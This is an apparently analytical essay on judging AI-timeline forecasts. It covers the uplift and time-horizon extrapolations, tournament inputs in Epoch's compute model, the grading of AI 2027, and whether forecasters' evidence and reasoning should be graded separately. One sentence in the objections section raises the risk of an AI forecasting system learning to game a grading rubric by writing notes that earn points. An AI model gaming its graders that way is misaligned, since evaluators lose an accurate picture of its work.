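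The faster trend also reflects both new evidence and integration. The authors attribute it to evidence from METR's new suite and new models' results, and to their own further analysis of existing data. Separating the effects of evidence and integration would require applying December's method of estimating the doubling time to April's data, and the project hasn't published that result. Readers can use the website's links to dated sets of parameters to swap one parameter at a time, but they can't reconstruct how an author chose the value. Kokotajlo also mentioned in December that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates, so outsiders couldn't examine all of his evidence.

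The same reruns are more informative about why the two authors disagree. The AI Futures Project reports that giving Kokotajlo's model Lifland's doubling time and required horizon brings its date within a month of November 2029, the date Lifland's full set of parameters produces. Lifland's published median was about half a year later than that because he adjusts the model's output. He thinks they disagree about the required horizon mostly because they differ on how reliable an automated coder must be and how to count the length of a task that many people do in parallel. New METR results would not settle either question.

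### Two more routes to the same date

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become less comfortable relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates a leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

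A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

This method makes the requirement less uncertain but depends on current uplift, which is harder to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on current uplift, based on a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4. The formula gives a date of about spring 2030 with the first value and autumn 2027 with the second, so uncertainty about current uplift alone shifts the date by about two and a half years.

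The growth rate is no more certain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo corrected for an unusually strong model and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months, then settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

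All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the same three authors chose the parameters for every method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had chosen them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters. For revenue, they assumed current growth of five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been about tenfold. They expected growth to slow, which may be right, but they already had a date in mind when they made that judgment.

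Overall, the authors' dates became slightly earlier, but the April and August forecasts are not strictly comparable because the authors also clarified the question. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for example. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. Someone who expects a pause could therefore accept every number in the model and still forecast a later date.

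The August update shows where forecasters used their own judgment to adjust the model's results. Kokotajlo set his date one month earlier than the model's. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. The AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update by late November 2026.

### Tournament forecasts in someone else's model

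These modelers chose inputs for their own equations. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute instead put inputs from participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which those participants hadn't built. The model, released in May 2023, estimates from scaling laws how much training compute transformative AI would need, then projects when spending, hardware and algorithms will supply it. The tournament had asked about spending on the largest AI training run and about algorithmic progress, so the researchers replaced Epoch's values for those inputs and kept nearly everything else.

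| | Epoch's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Participants' stated probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The participants' slower inputs delayed the model's median by 16 to 29 years, and growth in spending made the biggest difference. The superforecasters' inputs still produced a 53% chance by 2070, compared with the 3.75% they had stated in a survey after the tournament.

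At least one of the inputs, the model and the stated probability must therefore be wrong or misaligned. A superforecaster could say that the model is wrong because enough compute doesn't guarantee transformative AI. If she accepts the model, she has to give up either her spending forecast or her 3.75% estimate. She never endorsed the model, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove that she reasoned inconsistently.

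The median superforecaster expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. This gap is partly due to Epoch's use of research that came out after the tournament closed. Using Epoch's values would raise the model's probability by 2070 from 53% to 76%, even further from the superforecasters' 3.75%. Underestimated spending therefore can't explain the mismatch, and if the superforecasters' low probability was right, the model must be missing something important.

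Part of the gap may also come from the survey's definition of transformative AI, which required a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The model's estimate of when transformative AI arrives is based on training compute, and an AI system could be capable enough years before the economy grew that fast. The inputs also don't match exactly, because the tournament question on algorithms concerned image recognition and the researchers had to infer ranges for yearly growth from forecasts for particular years. These differences could shift the results by years, but they seem unlikely to explain the difference between 4% and 53%.

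### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made concrete predictions about benchmarks, revenue, computing power and coding uplift, so its authors could begin checking them within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate had risen to 70–90%, but not all of the increase reflects faster progress, because they had also dropped some older predictions and changed how they graded uplift.

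Individual misses are more useful than the average for finding the source of an error. The AI Futures Project explained that its uplift estimate for early 2025 had been too high because METR's study of AI's effect on programmers hadn't yet come out. It later estimated that uplift didn't reach that level until late 2025. A grader commented on Second Thoughts that the low uplift score mostly reflected this revision to the starting level, and much less a revision to the growth rate. The error therefore came from a gap in the evidence that no search in April 2025 could have filled.

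The authors' biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They suspect they chose a poor measure, because the survey they used shows no change even though AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. If they are right, the error came from how they turned their expectation into a measurable forecast. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened. We can't tell from the grade whether the authors misread Chinese policy or picked one plausible course of events among many.

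The overall pace is weaker evidence of when an automated coder will arrive. The authors calculate that it would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario is wrong only about speed. But its later stages depend on AI greatly accelerating AI research, which the predictions for 2025 hardly tested. Correcting this assumption in December added about two years to the forecast.

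Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores also doesn't settle which long-range forecast to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect similar scores and still have very different timelines, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example. Both could predict the 2025 scores correctly even though at least one of their timelines must be wrong.

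## Whether each stage needs its own evaluation

Anyone judging a long-range timeline today has to look at how the forecaster produced it. The need to grade her evidence and her reasoning separately is less obvious, because separate grades take more work than a single score, and experiments on judging people by their methods have produced conflicting results.

### The case for separate evaluation

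The argument for evaluating each stage separately starts from the fact that a forecast about 2035 will be scored long after people have acted on it. Evaluators therefore need something other than outcomes to go on, but the delay alone doesn't show that they need to evaluate each stage separately, because they could still give the whole forecast one grade.

Another premise is that a final score doesn't show what to fix. Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for inferring too little from the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later for inferring too much when Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that agencies respond to such criticism by lowering or raising their threshold for a warning. This trades missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse, without making analysts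 better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. AI forecasters who have underestimated progress could make the same mistake by moving all their dates a year earlier when their error came from overlooking one measurement.

Different faults also call for different practice. One contributor to *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?*, a discussion started by Linch (2020), lists knowing the relevant facts, building models and giving calibrated estimates as separate sub-skills. But if the remedies take little effort, a forecaster can read more and practise calibration without finding out which she needed.

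The last premise is that a forecaster can score well because her errors cancel. A long record would expose random errors, which cancel only by luck, but consistent errors can keep cancelling. For example, a forecaster who assumes too short a doubling time and too demanding a milestone could keep scoring well on similar questions for years. Asking her when time horizons will reach 167 hours would expose the first error, because the question involves no judgment about what a job requires.

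### Objections

One objection is that only outcomes can show that a process works. Careful-looking methods can be useless, as the pathologists' overall severity ratings were, and Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to test their training and incentives against measured accuracy. The reply is that evaluators need outcomes to choose their standards, but not every time they apply them. They can use six-month questions to learn which habits of research and reasoning correlate with accuracy, then look for those habits in a ten-year forecast. However, nobody has shown that the same habits help with both short and long forecasts. The reply is stronger for plain mistakes, such as a bug in a model's code or probabilities that contradict one another, because an evaluator can identify them without any outcome.

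Another objection is that the stages affect each other. An AI system that chose its quantitative model first then searched for different facts, and something similar happens in organisations. Tetlock and Mellers point out that central data sharing helps analysts connect pieces of information, while decentralised collection makes it easier to look for information worth connecting. An agency that evaluated only how well its analysts connect information might therefore make its collection worse.

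This is a good reason to distrust a single grade for gathering, but an evaluator can measure how much the stages depend on each other. Grading the evidence file on its own makes sense if a better file helps every forecaster about equally, but if it helps only some of them, the evaluator has to say which ones.

People may also learn to satisfy the checklist. Tetlock and Mellers warn that agencies under constant blame build bureaucracies that symbolise good practice and accomplish little else. Similarly, an AI system graded with a rubric could learn to write the kind of research notes that earn points. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using stage grades for diagnosis and continuing to reward accuracy. Experiments can test whether people forecast better under that arrangement than under pure process grading.

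### Rewarding method or accuracy

Psychologists distinguish *process accountability*, in which people answer for how they reached a judgment, from *outcome accountability*, in which they answer for how it turned out. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in a ten-month experiment during the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, with 1,850 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015.

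Everyone in the main comparison took a 90-minute course on forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally. Half of the process score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years: updating often, linking to sources, opening news stories and writing analytical comments. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the course. About 11 people rated each explanation, without seeing the probability or the writer's name.

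The table shows how accurate each group's average forecast was. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are about double the scores on the scale used so far.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of the group's comments that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Individuals judged on process started out about as accurate as those judged on accuracy, then fell behind on questions that opened later in the season. Individuals judged on both did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

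Some of the gap may come from differences in feedback rather than in what people were rewarded for. People judged on accuracy received scores about three times a month, as questions resolved. People judged on process could see how questions turned out, but they received monthly process scores and no detailed accuracy scores until the season ended, so they had less opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

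In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the group with the most reason to follow the guidelines was the least accurate. Perhaps good forecasters tend to use such guidelines anyway, and pressing everyone else to use them does little to improve their accuracy.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about grading the stages separately. Links and clicks are signs of gathering, and the explanations mostly show integration. But Chang and colleagues combined them into one score, so no forecaster learned that her research was fine but her weighting of the evidence was poor.

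Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. In the three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), people predicted a quantity from several cues. Process accountability improved their judgments in relatively simple tasks, but the advantage disappeared in more complex ones, where people had to read the cues as a pattern. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) found that people judged on process stuck too closely to a prescribed rule, while people judged on outcomes strayed too far from it. A forecaster judged on process might keep extending METR's trend after it had broken, and one judged on outcomes might abandon it after a single surprising model.

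*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine experiments, including the forecasting tournament, and found no clear overall difference between outcome and process accountability. People did better on complex tasks when held accountable for outcomes, and on simple tasks when held accountable for process. This fits the individual studies, but results varied enormously even within each type of task. The paper also lists the same group sizes for the tournament as for an unrelated computer simulation, which looks like an error.

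Later work suggests that the advantage of process accountability is not robust. Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, repeated the simple cue-learning task and found a much weaker effect in the same direction. In a different task, which combined past data with feedback, people judged on outcomes did slightly better than those judged on process. Across the dissertation's experiments, the differences were small and as likely to favour one kind of accountability as the other. Sluga suspects that selective publication may have made the earlier literature look more consistent than it was.

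Either kind of accountability may work poorly for AI timelines. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) reports that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. Outcome accountability, which did better in the tournament, also depends on frequent results, and a forecast for 2035 doesn't produce them. An organisation could reward accuracy on short-range AI questions and use stage grades only as private feedback, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

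### Should platforms collect reasons?

Nobody can evaluate the stages of a forecast if the forecaster submits only a number. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024) argues that forecasting platforms discard the most valuable part of the work, the rationale. Its author, a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, wants each forecast to include its reasons, the facts it depends on with links to primary sources, and where possible a model whose inputs readers can change. FutureSearch promotes itself as showing its reasoning, so the author has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, those facts would make a usable evidence file, and anyone could rerun the model with a different file.

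The essay attributes the shortage of reasons partly to tournaments. Organisers need many questions, usually at least 30, to identify the best forecasters, so a participant who spends ten hours on one question falls behind on the others. Some top forecasters reported spending more time preparing a talk about a single question than they would spend on it in a tournament with large prizes.

Commenters on the essay objected that reasons take a lot of work to write and are often unnecessary. People use weather forecasts without studying the models, because the forecasts have a good record. People can also use bare numbers to see that opinion has shifted, or that two people disagree and ought to talk. One commenter suspected that decision-makers ask for reasons because they don't trust the numbers, in which case they might also distrust reasons written by a language model.

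The weather comparison is weak for AI timelines because no long-range record exists. A more serious problem is that the best-informed people may stay silent. Another commenter argued that those who understand how to build advanced AI either don't want to hasten it or hope to build it first. A platform that required reasons could lose these people's forecasts as well as their reasons.

Forecasters' reasons also help when someone combines their forecasts. With only the probabilities, that person must guess how much the forecasters relied on the same evidence, and a list of sources would reduce the guesswork.

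Judging the reasons is harder than collecting them. In one set of tournament data, readers' ratings of explanations had almost no relation to accuracy, and in the accountability experiment the most persuasive comments came from the least accurate group. One commenter proposed rewarding comments that lead readers to update their forecasts. That might help readers, since 85% of such updates improved their accuracy whichever group wrote the comment, but it would be a poor way to find good forecasters.

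A commenter who works in pharmaceutical research suggested that a better standard would be to check whether the evidence establishes each important claim or only suggests it, and to seal that assessment before the outcome is known. Sealing it matters because people who know the outcome exaggerate how predictable it was. Platforms could ask everyone for a short list of sources and key numbers, then assess a sample of the submissions this way.

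### Four protocols

An evaluator with access to the forecasters can go further and control what they see. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Protocol | What it isolates | When outcomes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone forecasts from one fixed evidence file | Differences in how people read and weigh the same material | To find out whose weighting is more accurate |
| Forecasters exchange files | The effect of the file, the effect of the forecaster, and how far each depends on the other | To explain error, but not disagreement |
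| Forecasters repeat an estimate from the same file | Each forecaster's inconsistency | Never |
| Forecasters record conditional forecasts before new evidence arrives | Whether they weigh new evidence as they said they would | To find out whether the planned weighting was right |

Giving forecasters a fixed file of evidence is the simplest test to run, but it doesn't measure how well they search, and whoever compiles the file determines which mistakes they can make. Collecting repeated estimates is also easy, but mistakes that a forecaster makes every time won't show up.

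Conditional forecasts need more explanation. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an automated coder will arrive by the end of 2029. She thinks there is a 30% chance that METR's next record for the 80% time horizon will exceed 10 hours, and says that if it does, she will raise her estimate to 60%. Her estimate for the other case is then fixed by arithmetic:

(0.40 − 0.30 × 0.60) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 31%

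If she gives 25% for that case instead, her answers imply an overall chance of 35.5%, not 40%. An evaluator can point out the contradiction the same day. The study of cruxes couldn't detect such contradictions, because the researchers calculated the last figure from the others instead of asking for it.

Now suppose METR reports 12 hours and she moves only to 50%. She may have hesitated to give the result as much weight as she had planned, or she may have read something in the meantime that lowered her estimate. A dated list of what she has read since the first forecast would help distinguish these explanations.

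### Exchanging files

Exchanging files is the closest of the four to the substitution test. Suppose Ana and Ben are forecasting the longest 80% time horizon that METR will have reported by the end of 2027. The question would need to specify the task suite and how to treat cheating, or they might be forecasting different quantities.

Ana's file ends with the 3.1-hour horizon that Claude Mythos Preview reached in April 2026. Ben's file also contains a later result, invented for this example, of 12 hours for a model released in December 2026. Ana assumes that horizons double every six months, and Ben assumes every four months. Each makes a forecast from each file.

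| | From Ana's file | From Ben's file |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecast | 31 hours | 48 hours |
| Ben's forecast | 99 hours | 96 hours |

The later result raises Ana's forecast by half but hardly affects Ben's, because a four-month doubling time already implied about 12 hours by December.

The table shows why Ana and Ben disagree, even before the outcome is known. Using their own files, Ana estimates 31 hours and Ben estimates 96, a gap of 1.6 doublings. The Shapley value attributes 0.3 of those doublings to the files and 1.3 to the forecasters' assumptions. To understand each other, they should discuss growth rates instead of exchanging links.

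Explaining their errors takes an outcome. If METR reports 60 hours, the errors, measured in doublings, are:

| | From Ana's file | From Ben's file |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's error | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Ben's error | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Ben's file reduces Ana's error by 0.62 doublings but his own by only 0.05. Ben is more accurate than Ana when both use her file, and less accurate when both use his. So on this question, the value of the better file depends on who uses it, and who integrates evidence better depends on which file they use. If METR reported 100 hours instead, Ben would be more accurate with either file. One outcome can't establish which assumption is sound, so the evaluator needs many such questions.

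Ben will still remember the 12-hour result when he reads Ana's file, so organisers could have each forecaster research half the questions and receive other people's files for the rest. The results would compare groups of people, and the files would leave out anything a researcher knew but didn't write down.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an evaluator gives forecasters two versions of a file for each question and compares their Brier scores, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The number of questions she needs is

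n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Here the difference is the true average gap in scores, and the standard deviation measures how much that gap varies from question to question. With these constants, she has an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is 0.15 and the difference is 0.02, about the improvement that training produced in the Good Judgment Project, she needs about 440 questions.

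To test whether the stages interact, she has to compare two of these gaps, such as how much a better file helps Ana and how much it helps Ben. If the two gaps vary independently, the variance doubles, so she needs twice as many questions.

| Difference to detect | Questions for one comparison | Questions for the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,760 | 3,530 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 880 |
| 0.04 | 110 | 220 |

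The gaps may not be independent, since Ana and Ben are forecasting the same events. If the gaps have a correlation of 0.5, estimating the interaction takes no more questions than making a single comparison.

Comparing the average forecasts of large groups also helps. The statistics Chang and colleagues report for their process and outcome groups imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.08 on this scale. With that standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 130 questions but also hundreds of forecasters.

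Reliable counts of how many AI questions resolve each year are hard to find, so the tournaments are only a rough guide. Chang and colleagues had 137 questions in ten months, drawn from all of world politics. At that rate, 440 questions would take about two years and eight months, and 880 more than five years. If an organiser could find 50 good AI questions a year, 440 would take about 9 years and 880 about 18.

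Even that assumes the questions are independent. Suppose the 50 questions depend on two model releases, 25 on each, and the score gaps within each set correlate at 0.1. The 50 questions would then carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, and a test that needs 440 independent questions would take 30 years. Writing more questions about the same two models would add little.

### When it is worth the cost

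Checks that can be done before the outcome is known are worth doing for almost any important timeline. Repeating an estimate takes an afternoon, recording conditional forecasts takes less, and both can expose faults that would otherwise stay hidden for years. When two forecasters' dates lead to different policies, exchanging files is also worthwhile because it helps them find out what they disagree about, even if nobody can yet tell who is right.

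Measuring how much accuracy is lost at each stage makes most sense for AI forecasting systems, because developers can run them on hundreds of questions from many fields and will use the results to decide what to improve. Search improved several of the systems tested on recent questions by 0.03 or more, a difference developers could detect with about 200 independent questions if the standard deviation were 0.15.

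The full crossed experiment is rarely worth running for human forecasts of AI. An exception might be a government office choosing between paying for access to unpublished test results and hiring people who are better at weighing public ones. Even then, the office would probably have to run the experiment on questions from other fields and assume that the findings also apply to AI. The experiment isn't worth running if the office can afford both options or would make the same choice whatever the findings.
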